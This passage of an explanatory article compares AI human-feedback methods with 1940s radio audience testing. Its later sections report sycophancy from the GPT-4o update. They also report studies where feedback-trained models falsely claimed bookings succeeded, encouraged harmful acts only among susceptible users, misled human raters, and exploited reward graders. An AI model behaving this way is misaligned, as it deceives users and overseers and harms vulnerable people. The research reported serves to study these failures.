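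Lightman and colleagues tested the reward model by having it choose the best of many solutions to each problem. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics and science, its choice was correct 72.9 percent of the time. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right scored 63.8 percent, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3 percent. The two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a second comparison on identical solutions. Training on step labels gave better results again, although in that test the labels came from a larger reward model instead of people.

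An earlier study by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found similar final performance with either kind of feedback on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains the difference, because in their own results a small number of step labels does about as well as a large number of final answers.

### How consistently do people mark errors?

Translation researchers have marked errors in text for many years, and their studies give a better idea of how consistent the marks are. In the standard method, MQM, trained experts highlight each error and record its category and severity. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, tested a simpler method, ESA. Raters highlight errors as minor or major, without naming a category, and then score the passage from 0 to 100.

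The typical ESA rater took 34 seconds per passage on English-to-German translations, and the typical MQM expert took 49 seconds. The experts also earned twice as much per hour, so an ESA rating cost roughly a third as much as an MQM rating.

The highlights were not very consistent. When experts repeated the MQM task two months later, their new marks overlapped with their old ones only about 29 percent of the time. Differences between groups were even larger, so a count of marked errors depends heavily on who does the marking. One group of experts marked 0.53 errors per passage, while another had marked 3.37 in the same translations.

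Kocmi and colleagues also damaged some translations by replacing a few words with random ones. ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score in 86 percent of cases but highlighted the random words in only 56 percent. So even an obvious fault can lower a rater's score without being highlighted. Perhaps for this reason, the raters' overall scores matched an independent expert evaluation better than scores calculated from their highlights did. The researchers recommend collecting both, and a developer who collected only highlights would lose the more reliable measure.

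Other people can check existing marks. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), experts reviewed earlier marks from people or automatic systems, which improved the quality of the ratings. Starting from automatic marks saved little time, 12 percent for Chinese-to-English translation and 2 percent for English-to-German.

Images raise a similar problem, except that people mark areas instead of sentences. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had three people examine each of 18,000 generated images. The raters clicked on parts that looked implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, and on parts that didn't match the request. Each click covered a disk with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. The raters also marked any words in the request that the image had ignored and gave the image four scores, each out of five.

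For about 85 percent of images, the three scores differed by no more than one point. For the clicks, the researchers averaged the three people's disks, so the areas that everyone marked stood out most. A model trained on this data learned to predict both clicks and scores. When the researchers retrained an image generator on pictures with high predicted plausibility, judges preferred the new version in 52 percent of comparisons and the old one in 17 percent. That improvement came from the scores. The researchers also used the predicted click locations to repaint faulty areas, but they give only examples of the results, with no measured comparison.

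### Automatic graders

Step labels from people are expensive, so researchers soon looked for substitutes. One method has a model complete a solution several times from a given step and counts the step as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. This can count a wrong step as correct, because the model may recover from a mistake or reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared graders trained on labels from three sources. It used a score that rewards both finding the first wrong step and recognizing a solution with no errors.

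| Source of the labels | Number of solutions or samples | Score for locating errors | Accuracy when choosing the best of eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Lightman and colleagues' data) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Repeated completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels were clearly best for finding the error, even though there were fewer of them. But the order reversed for choosing among finished solutions, and taking the most common answer, at 66.2 percent, beat all three. A grader can help select good solutions even if it can't locate the errors in bad ones.

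By 2026, much of this work no longer required people. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a grader without correctness labels, using the probabilities that a language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. When choosing among eight solutions, it did as well as a grader trained on human labels (60.1 percent compared with 60.0). When the graders were used to supply rewards, one model learned to exploit the human-trained grader within 50 rounds of training but showed no sign of exploiting the unsupervised one. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their grader may still be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors.

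*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model wrote each step of a proof in ordinary language and again in Lean's formal language. Lean checked the formal steps in order, and a second model discarded failures caused only by the formal notation. This produced 152,000 labeled steps without human raters.

A small grader trained on these automatic labels outscored one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels on four of five benchmarks, but scored lower on the fifth, 74.9 to 83.0. On 200 new proofs, it labeled every step correctly in 74.7 percent, compared with 60.3 percent for the grader trained on human labels. Four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 71.7 and 80.3 percent without special training. The automatic labels were rather strict. Another model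 reviewed 60 of the steps that the method had labeled as mathematical errors of the two most common types, and judged 26 of them sound.

Automatic labels can now replace human ones for much of mathematics, although they can still be less reliable, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026. The evidence is weaker for AI agents, which search the web and use other tools. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts labeled each step of an agent's work and agreed 89.1 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.767. Three reference models agreed with the final human labels only 66.9 to 72.1 percent of the time. Those models were available in early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

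Many researchers now combine human and model annotation. For *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which concerns agents that analyze data, a language model assigned the rewards for each step, and the researchers checked its labels against those of human experts before using it on a large scale. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares error highlights by GPT-5.2 and three other models with those of professional translators. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), the researchers turned their instructions for human annotators into a prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which then highlighted how AI answers dealt with a user's false statement.

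The same has happened with images. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the usual whole-image rewards all missed structural flaws, and that adding an automatic detector for such flaws reduced them. In each of these cases, people still define what counts as an error, and they often check the grader against human judgement. Likes and dislikes have no equivalent of Lean, and CH-Wang and colleagues have not yet tried replacing their human raters.

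### Second thoughts

A highlight records what a reader thinks after having time to reconsider. In the radio program narrated by the devil, listeners pressed red because they couldn't tell who the narrator was. Someone reading the script would find out at the end and might then leave those passages unmarked. The producer would then not learn that the audience had been confused for most of the program.

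The delay is an advantage when raters are checking facts. Wu and colleagues' raters could look through the Wikipedia passages before calling a sentence false. For boredom, irritation or confusion, the first reaction may be what the developer wants to know. A list of reasons to tick may also draw attention to faults that are easy to name, much as students rated jam differently when they analyzed their reasons. None of these studies recorded readers' immediate reactions to the same text, so it isn't known how often second thoughts change a mark.

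### Who decides where a fault begins and ends?

The radio researchers could divide a program into seconds without considering its meaning, but a text has no such neutral unit. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line, so the model's formatting determined what the raters judged. Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines. *StepWiser* (2025) divided the reasoning into coherent chunks, then trained a model to judge each one.

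The choice of which parts to mark affects the results. If an answer gives a thirty-day deadline in one sentence and a ninety-day deadline in another, a rater may mark either sentence or both. Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling a proof after a false step, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues labeled every later step as wrong. One of the five benchmarks used by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues normally counts only the faulty steps themselves, so they had to use another of that benchmark's scores to avoid penalizing graders for following the instruction to mark later steps wrong.

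Omissions are even harder to mark, because there is nothing to highlight. If the advice about the deposit leaves out that the tenant must object in writing, a rater can highlight every sentence and still not mark the fault. Kocmi and colleagues provided a special tag for missing content, and Wu and colleagues judged completeness over the whole answer. Liang and colleagues found it unclear where to click when an object was missing from an image, and suspected that this made their data less reliable.

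## How do the reactions of AI raters differ from those of a live audience?

The listeners in a Program Analyzer session all heard the same recording at the same speed. Nobody could skip a dull commercial or replay a confusing line. When several people let go of the green button within a few seconds, the researchers could add up the changes and look for a cause in the script.

Raters read at different speeds, so they don't all reach the same passage at the same time. Someone who reads 300 words a minute reaches the hundredth word of an AI answer after 20 seconds, and someone who reads 150 words a minute gets there after 40. A developer can line up their reactions by word instead of by second, but raters may still read the words in a different order. For example, a tenant may skip an answer's explanation of the law to read the draft letter first, then find the explanation tedious because they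 already have what they wanted. And if a rater leaves a passage unmarked, they may never have looked at it.

The studio test was also artificial, because listeners had to sit through the whole program at a fixed pace. Hollonquist and Suchman noted that people in a theater expect to stay for the whole play, while radio listeners rarely stay with a program once it has confused or annoyed them. Some of the presses late in a program therefore came from people who would have switched off at home. A chatbot user is free to leave, but leaving doesn't show which sentence made them leave.

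A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a hundred tenants who ask about their deposits will get a hundred different answers. Nobody can draw a program profile from one reader per answer. A developer can show a single answer to fifty raters, but has to pay for fifty readings.

Users can also choose when to judge. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that lets people donate their chatbot conversations to researchers. On one supported chat site, users can give each response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as they read it. They can also rate a whole conversation up to 24 hours later. By then, a tenant who asked the chatbot about a deadline might have discovered that the answer was wrong.

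### Do people in a room react independently?

The radio listeners held their buttons out of one another's sight, but they could still hear laughter and see one another's faces.

In *Consuming with Others*, Ramanathan and McGill (2007) tested whether seeing another viewer affects a person's moment-by-moment ratings. Students watched a comedy sketch and moved a joystick to show how much they liked it at each moment. Some watched alone, and others sat beside another student, either in view of each other or separated by a partition. According to Chicago Booth's *Just One Look*, a summary of the research, the ratings of pairs who could see each other rose and fell together over periods of more than 30 seconds. The ratings of pairs separated by a partition were no more alike than those of people who had watched alone. The students who could see each other didn't always laugh at the same jokes,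 so the influence affected their general mood more than their response to a particular line.

In a second experiment, the researchers secretly filmed pairs of students watching a short film. Pairs who exchanged more glances had more similar ratings, and pairs with more similar ratings liked the film better afterwards. Students who were enjoying the film may also have looked at each other more, so the glances may not fully explain these results. *Collective satiation* reports an effect in the other direction, in which people tire of a repeated pleasure sooner when they feel they are sharing the experience.

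If listeners influence one another, a test has fewer independent opinions than people. Statisticians estimate the loss with this formula:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective number of listeners is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of listeners, m is the number in each session, and ρ is the correlation between the reactions of people in the same session beyond what the program itself produces. If 40 people listen in groups of ten and ρ is only 0.1, the effective number is 40 / 1.9, or about 21. Nobody knows the value of ρ for the radio tests, but a scene that pleased one lively group could have looked more popular than it was.

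The influence can be much stronger when people see a display of everyone's reactions. During election debates, some broadcasters show a moving line, called the worm, that tracks the average approval of a small panel of undecided voters. For *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011) invited 150 students to watch the last British debate of 2010 live, with a worm that the researchers secretly controlled. They randomly assigned the students to two lecture theaters, and the worm favored the prime minister, Gordon Brown, in one and Nick Clegg in the other. When the favored candidate spoke, the line rose 25 percent more steeply than a neutral version and fell 25 percent less steeply. The researchers did the reverse for the other candidates.

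| Who won the debate? | Brown | Clegg | Cameron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the worm that favored Brown | 47% | 35% | 13% |
| Students who saw the worm that favored Clegg | 9% | 79% | 4% |

The worm also affected which candidate the students wanted as prime minister. Even students who said they disagreed with the worm tended to say that the candidate it favored had won. Only 13 percent were sure that the researchers had manipulated it, and excluding the suspicious students did not change the pattern of results.

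The size of the effect is less certain because each group sat together in one room. If a few people in the Clegg room laughed at Brown, the mood could have spread, and that would look like an effect of the worm. But Davis and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students used dials to rate parts of a 1984 American debate while watching a fake line that they believed was their own group's average. The students thought better of whichever candidate the line favored. In another experiment, with clips from a television talent show, a negative line lowered viewers' ratings but a positive one didn't raise them.

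AI raters usually work alone, so they influence one another less than members of a live audience do. A developer would lose that advantage by showing them how earlier readers had marked an answer. The panels behind the televised worms were often tiny (the broadcaster ITV used 20 voters in 2010), and a few early marks on an AI answer could have a similarly disproportionate influence on later raters.

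### Guessing what somebody else would like

Radio listeners only had to say whether they liked what they heard, while an AI rater often has to judge on behalf of a user they have never met. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), paid annotators compared 175 pairs of conversations and guessed which system the user would find more satisfying. Two people judged each pair, and they agreed only 47.4 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.189, slightly better than chance.

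The annotators agreed more often with two AI judges, 59 percent of the time on average. That doesn't show that the AI judges understood the users better, since the comparison didn't include the users' own verdicts. Some of the disagreement came from ties. Annotators said "about the same" in 22 percent of their ratings, and agreement between them rose to 65.1 percent when the researchers left out the ties.

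*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compared outsiders' ratings of conversations with those of the people who took part, and examined 33 conversations in which the two differed by at least two points. The ratings differed mainly because the two groups had different patience with the length of the responses. Someone who needs an answer may resent a long one more than someone paid to read it. Outsiders also missed some of the users' annoyance at rude or out-of-date replies.

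In the same research, outsiders came closer to the users' own ratings when they judged individual turns than when they judged whole conversations, a more encouraging result for detailed feedback. Consulting one another brought the outsiders' scores closer to the users' scores, but did little to help them tell which conversations users had preferred.

The gap sometimes depends on a person's circumstances. In *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (2024), annotators judged how much people had enjoyed talking to a robot, and were right about many participants but substantially wrong about others. The robot repeated its questions to several people, but one person may have found this offensive because of the topic. A rater who reads the advice about a rental deposit would likewise not know that the tenant had already been evicted once.

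Even when outsiders agree, they may be judging the wrong thing. They can miss a failure that a real customer would discover, such as a plane ticket that was never booked. For *GAUGE* (2026), three people independently rated 150 conversations in which AI agents carried out tasks for simulated users. Their satisfaction ratings were fairly consistent, with an alpha of 0.79. But the agent had failed the task in 57.5 percent of the conversations they rated as satisfactory, almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3 percent). A satisfactory rating was therefore no evidence that the agent had done its job.

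### Instructions and the people who follow them

Instructions made little difference to the radio listeners, who kept reacting to a drama as a whole when the researchers asked them to judge only its production. Written guidelines can affect raters much more. In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues had separate groups of 20 people decide whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. People who followed their own beliefs agreed only slightly, with a kappa of about 0.2, while those given detailed guidelines reached almost 0.8.

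The guidelines replaced twenty personal standards with one, without changing how anyone felt about the posts. A developer needs a single standard when there is a policy to enforce. But high agreement among raters who share a rulebook is no evidence that the public would agree with them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize ordinary RLHF on these grounds in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, arguing that expert annotators who work from guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users.

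The same raters can also be given different instructions at different stages. OpenAI employed about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Long Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that these contractors put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Raters might therefore have preferred a fluent answer with a wrong deadline during training but rejected it in the final evaluations.

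Guidelines leave room for judgement, which a rater's background can affect. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that people with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A team of raters from one political group could agree closely and still train a reward model to apply a biased standard. For the PRISM dataset (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues asked people born in 75 countries to rate their own conversations with 21 AI models, and recorded who gave each rating. This is closer to the radio test because people reported their own preferences.

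### How many raters does an answer need?

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) measured how much raters differ when they all have the same task. They recruited 124 people online to read conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The raters had to take the point of view of the person looking for a film and score 18 qualities from 1 to 5.

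Some raters were much stricter than others, so two people could disagree about every score and still agree about which conversation was better. For most of the qualities, a measure that required identical scores found no reliability at all. Once Müller and colleagues allowed for each rater's strictness as a separate source of variation, they found a consistent signal, though a weak one. (Asking raters to compare two answers avoids the problem, because a strict rater is strict with both.)

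If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The last column of the table gives this formula's estimate of how many raters it would take to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

| Quality | One rater | Average of about five | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
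| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 22 |

A few dozen radio listeners gave a fair idea of which scenes were popular, and an AI developer would need nearly as many raters to judge qualities such as rapport. The exact numbers may not apply to chatbots, because the study used only conversations between two humans about films. It also measured whether raters agreed with one another, not whether they were right about how the person looking for a film had felt.

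Many of the 18 scores rose and fell together, as if raters had formed one general impression and used it to answer every question. The scores for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system were almost interchangeable. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect and recommend asking about fewer qualities.

Haste or fatigue may have contributed. Each rater read ten conversations and gave 180 scores in a median time of about 23 minutes, which is less than eight seconds per score, including reading time. Each rater earned £3.75, or a little over £9 an hour. The researchers included attention checks and a nonsensical conversation, and removed seven people's work, but a tired person who is still reading can pass such checks. Comparing the scores raters gave the same conversation early and late in a batch would be a better test of fatigue.

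The radio audience had an easier job than AI raters because a session involved one program and two buttons. Most of the listeners were new to the task. Someone who has rated thousands of AI answers may notice a stock phrase that a first-time user would find charming, or may no longer notice it.

### What an average conceals

Radio researchers tried to choose listeners who resembled a program's intended audience, such as schoolchildren for the comedy about teenagers. They could also look for differences within the group, as they did with the drama about occupied Yugoslavia, where 16 of the 59 listeners had close relatives in the armed forces.

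The two groups differed most towards the end. The other 43 listeners gradually lost interest after a musical passage. Among the 16, approval rose to a peak when an old man told how he had tried to help the war effort and been sent home. Hollonquist and Suchman thought these listeners needed reassurance that people at home mattered too.

The average for all 59 listeners is

overall score = (16/59) × score of the 16 + (43/59) × score of the 43

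If the old man's speech had scored +1.0 with the first group and +0.1 with the second, the overall score would have been about +0.34. A producer who saw only that number might have cut the speech as only mildly pleasant, although it meant a great deal to more than a quarter of the audience. The researchers paid special attention to the 16 because they expected more families to have someone in the forces as the war went on, and a simple average can't account for that change in the audience.

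In another test, researchers divided listeners into those who liked a program as it was, those who would improve it a bit and those who would improve it a great deal. For each group, they ranked the parts of the program by number of likes. The rankings of the most and least satisfied groups had a correlation of −.31, so parts that pleased one group more tended to please the other less. With a jazz recording, 54 percent of "hot jazz" fans pressed green for more than half of it, compared with 22 percent of those who preferred "sweet swing". The researchers suggested replacing a trombone passage with a vocal that both groups might enjoy, a change they could not have worked out from a combined curve.

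A reward model trained on pooled choices can hide disagreement between groups of raters. Suppose most raters find a step-by-step explanation of deposit law patronizing, but people new to the country depend on it. The model will learn to give such explanations lower scores. To detect this disagreement, a developer would have to record who each rater was and have enough people from each group read similar answers.

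### Who presses thumbs-up?

The people most like a live audience are a chatbot's own users, who react to answers they wanted, but they rarely press anything. At one moment in the comedy about teenagers, 33 of the 49 children were holding down a button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that 372 software developers at Google used the thumbs buttons of their AI assistant on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent, over nine weeks. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1 percent of messages in Meta's chatbot received a heart.

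A rating attached to a specific point is slightly more useful. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where an AI system reviews research papers and users can vote on each of its comments. Users upvoted 1.5 percent of the comments and downvoted 1.0 percent. Most of the downvoted comments were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail, so the downvotes helped to identify faults.

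Nam and colleagues think people have little reason to interrupt their work to give feedback. Difficulty isn't the main obstacle. In a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, reported in *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), 95 percent of those who had used the feedback features found them easy. Satisfied users may have the least reason to give feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25 percent of users' messages, and explains that people often leave once they have what they need.

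This can badly distort the result. Suppose 10,000 people read an answer and 9,000 are satisfied. If 0.2 percent of the satisfied readers press thumbs-up and 4 percent of the others press thumbs-down, the developer receives 18 positive ratings and 40 negative ones. That means 0.58 percent of readers responded, a rate similar to Google's, and 69 percent of the ratings are negative although 90 percent of the readers were satisfied. Counting only hearts could distort the result the other way, because a heart can only express approval.

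The users who respond also differ from those who don't. In the survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, daily users were more likely to have pressed the thumbs buttons, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to have written comments, though both links were fairly weak. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63 percent were men. These figures don't describe ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers had looked for people who gave feedback and recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts. The 78 respondents who had not used any of the feedback features most often said they didn't know about them.

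People who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development or improve the system's performance. Social and ethical concerns were the least common motive on the list. Users couldn't change a rating after submitting it or discuss it with others through the interface. The radio listeners could explain themselves in the interview, although some denied having pressed red when they were in the minority.

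Reactions also depend on the subject of the conversation. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, so even excellent advice about a rental deposit would probably attract few. They also found that people often used hearts as a friendly goodbye. A heart on the last message may therefore refer to the whole conversation.

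### Is feedback from users too noisy to use?

Rare signals can still be reliable in large numbers. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict hearts and used it to score ten versions of Meta's chatbot. The model's average scores correlated at .95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts. This shows that hearts follow some stable feature of the responses, but that feature may not be quality, and the researchers found that the model sometimes penalized justified refusals.

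Users give feedback in words much more often than through thumbs ratings. Nam and colleagues had an AI model classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages, such as "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" It found approval or frustration in about 8 percent of turns, more than 13 times the share that had a thumbs rating. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the model's label was right 75 percent of the time. Frustration was far more common than approval, so this method still misses satisfied users who say nothing.

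In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) doubted that users' praise and complaints make good training material. In two large collections of chatbot conversations, they found that praise was rare and sometimes rewarded the wrong behavior, as when users thanked a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Complaints were more common. Training a model on answers rewritten to address them improved its performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complicated ones.

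In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that the feedback is useful and that AI judges fail to recognize the improvement. They had two AI models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint.

| Model that revised the answer | Fixed the problem without the complaint | Fixed it with the complaint |
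|---|---|---|
| Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller | 26% | 53% |

They then picked out the cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem. In those cases, an AI judge preferred that revision 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. If the deposit answer gave the wrong deadline and only the revision that used the tenant's complaint corrected it, the judge might still prefer the version with the wrong deadline because it was better written.

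The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it looks from these numbers. To decide whether each problem had been fixed, an AI model checked whether the revision addressed the complaint, which favors revisions written by a model that had seen the complaint. Its decisions also agreed poorly with those of human annotators (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much higher (kappa 0.81) in a more controlled test, in which the researchers deliberately put errors into good answers. Feedback in that test raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3 to 95.6 percent and the smaller one's from 42.7 to 77.9 percent. But an AI model wrote that feedback about errors that definitely existed, whereas real users are often vague and some are wrong.

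Users may also want something that nobody else does. One user in the study asked for a pasta recipe and later complained that it should have been vegan. An AI model judged that only 47.9 percent of the real complaints should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with most of its decisions. The other complaints could help a chatbot adapt to one person, but a developer who trained a general model on them would be applying individual preferences to everyone.

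## What happens when something is tuned to momentary approval?

Radio researchers mostly used moment-by-moment reactions to find the places where an audience lost interest, then let a writer decide what to do about each one. Developers who train an AI system on people's approval treat that approval as the goal and keep whatever raises it, because the training algorithm makes the changes itself.

### Who decided on the changes?

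Hollonquist and Suchman called the Program Analyzer a "clinical" instrument and treated each program as a new case with its own problems. Their recommendations only indicated the direction a change should take, and the people who wrote and produced the program remained responsible for it.

Program makers sometimes ignored the advice. Earlier tests had warned against very short dramatic scenes that gave listeners no time to get to know the characters, but the makers of a program about the war used several anyway. The profile dipped at every one, and listeners said they rarely knew who was talking. In the same program, a Jewish refugee boy told the story of his escape. The producer worried that a formal reading would be dull, and the director hesitantly let the boy talk as naturally as he could. His story was one of the high points.

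Radio programs were also tuned to approval to some extent. CBS wanted to know which programs would be hits, and the producers of one serial kept revising it in response to tests. But a person had to approve every revision, and could keep an unpopular villain because the plot needed one. That person could also care about results that the buttons didn't register, such as whether soldiers who liked an Army film were any more willing to fight.

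### Adorno's objection

The philosopher Theodor Adorno, who directed musical research at Lazarsfeld's radio project, belonged to a group of German critical theorists in exile in New York. According to Schmidt, these theorists were unenthusiastic about testing programs with the analyzer because they thought radio had already distorted the tastes the device would record. If stations play one kind of song until everybody knows it, listeners will press green when they hear it, and the results will favor more of the same.

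The radio tests slightly support this argument, since listeners approved of familiar songs sooner than new ones. But people may enjoy familiar music however they came to know it, so the pattern doesn't prove that radio had distorted their taste.

Lazarsfeld's reply was mostly practical. He kept testing programs, but he also defended Adorno's work to the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for it, and invited guests from the foundation and the networks to hear Adorno present it. The foundation stopped funding the work despite Lazarsfeld's repeated objections. John Marshall, a foundation officer, doubted that Adorno had much drive to find remedies for the faults he identified. In a later letter, quoted by Schmidt, Lazarsfeld accepted much of the criticism, writing that radio avoided controversy and reduced variety "by forcing us to take what we get instead of getting what we want".

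Adorno's objection matters little when the test is used to find a confusing scene, because listeners who can't tell who is speaking have a problem whatever their taste. It matters much more when a broadcaster uses the scores to choose programs, because listeners can't press the green button for a kind of program they have never heard. It matters most when a developer repeatedly retrains a system on reactions to its own earlier output, because that output teaches users what to expect.

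### A comedy that viewers laughed at and marked down

The American television comedy *All in the Family* tested badly and then succeeded. Its main character, Archie Bunker, is a bigot who quarrels with his family. The network ABC showed the pilot to a test audience and turned the series down because the responses were so poor, according to EBSCO's *All in the Family Confronts Controversial Issues (TV)*.

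CBS also tested the pilot, using dials instead of buttons. Viewers turned the dial right when they enjoyed a moment and left when it bored or offended them. Norman Lear, who created the series, watched from behind one-way glass. In his autobiography, *Even This I Get to Experience*, he recalls that viewers howled with laughter while dialing left. CBS broadcast the series anyway, starting in January 1971. It ran for nine seasons and often reached 50 million viewers a week, according to American Heritage (2021).

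Lear thought nobody wanted to tell a room full of strangers that they approved of Archie's insults. Two large gauges above the television displayed the group's reactions, which may have made them more self-conscious. Viewers may also have sincerely disapproved of what made them laugh, and a single dial can't record both reactions.

This story comes from a memoir by someone with every reason to enjoy it. One famous exception also doesn't show that test audiences are usually wrong, since few people write about programs that tested badly and then failed. But CBS executives could overrule the test results, whereas an automatic rule that kept only what scored well would have dropped the series.

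### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and started to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was an extreme case of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

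OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

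Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judged such trials partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. The radio researchers had done much the same when they retested their revised opening on the Program Analyzer. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results. It later called this the wrong decision.

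OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and gave no figures separating the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. An experiment by Han and colleagues at Meta isolated the effect of approval. They trained three versions of a chatbot, varying only the weight given in training to a model that predicted heart reactions. Each version answered at least a million requests from real users.

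| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The tuned versions were more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They said goodbye more often because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing.

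The 28 percent increase was also small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128, even though the training changed the tone for everybody. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices, so it doesn't prove that users found the answers less useful. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return the following week, but that correlation doesn't show that tuning a chatbot to earn hearts keeps more users.

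### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied more serious harm in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). For ethical and practical reasons, they used other language models to simulate users. They started with a small model that already had safety training, had it talk to the simulated users, trained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

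In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged them.

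Users probably wouldn't all reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users doing so. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The model learned to recognize them, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The finding held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

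An average across all users would hide how the model treats susceptible ones. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, only 200 of 10,000 conversations would involve one, and a standard test might include none. The model trained with that share of susceptible users scored about the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples reduced the harm very little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model steered people away from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

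These results show what the training can do when some users reward bad behavior, but not how many real users would. The researchers wrote the clues that distinguished the susceptible users, and they acknowledge that one of their other settings was unrealistic. Paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about them.

### Convincing raters of wrong answers

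Paid raters can still be persuaded. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a computer program.

The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each argument, and gave 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. They paid the evaluators more for correct judgements. For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions, some from before RLHF and some from after, without knowing which were which.

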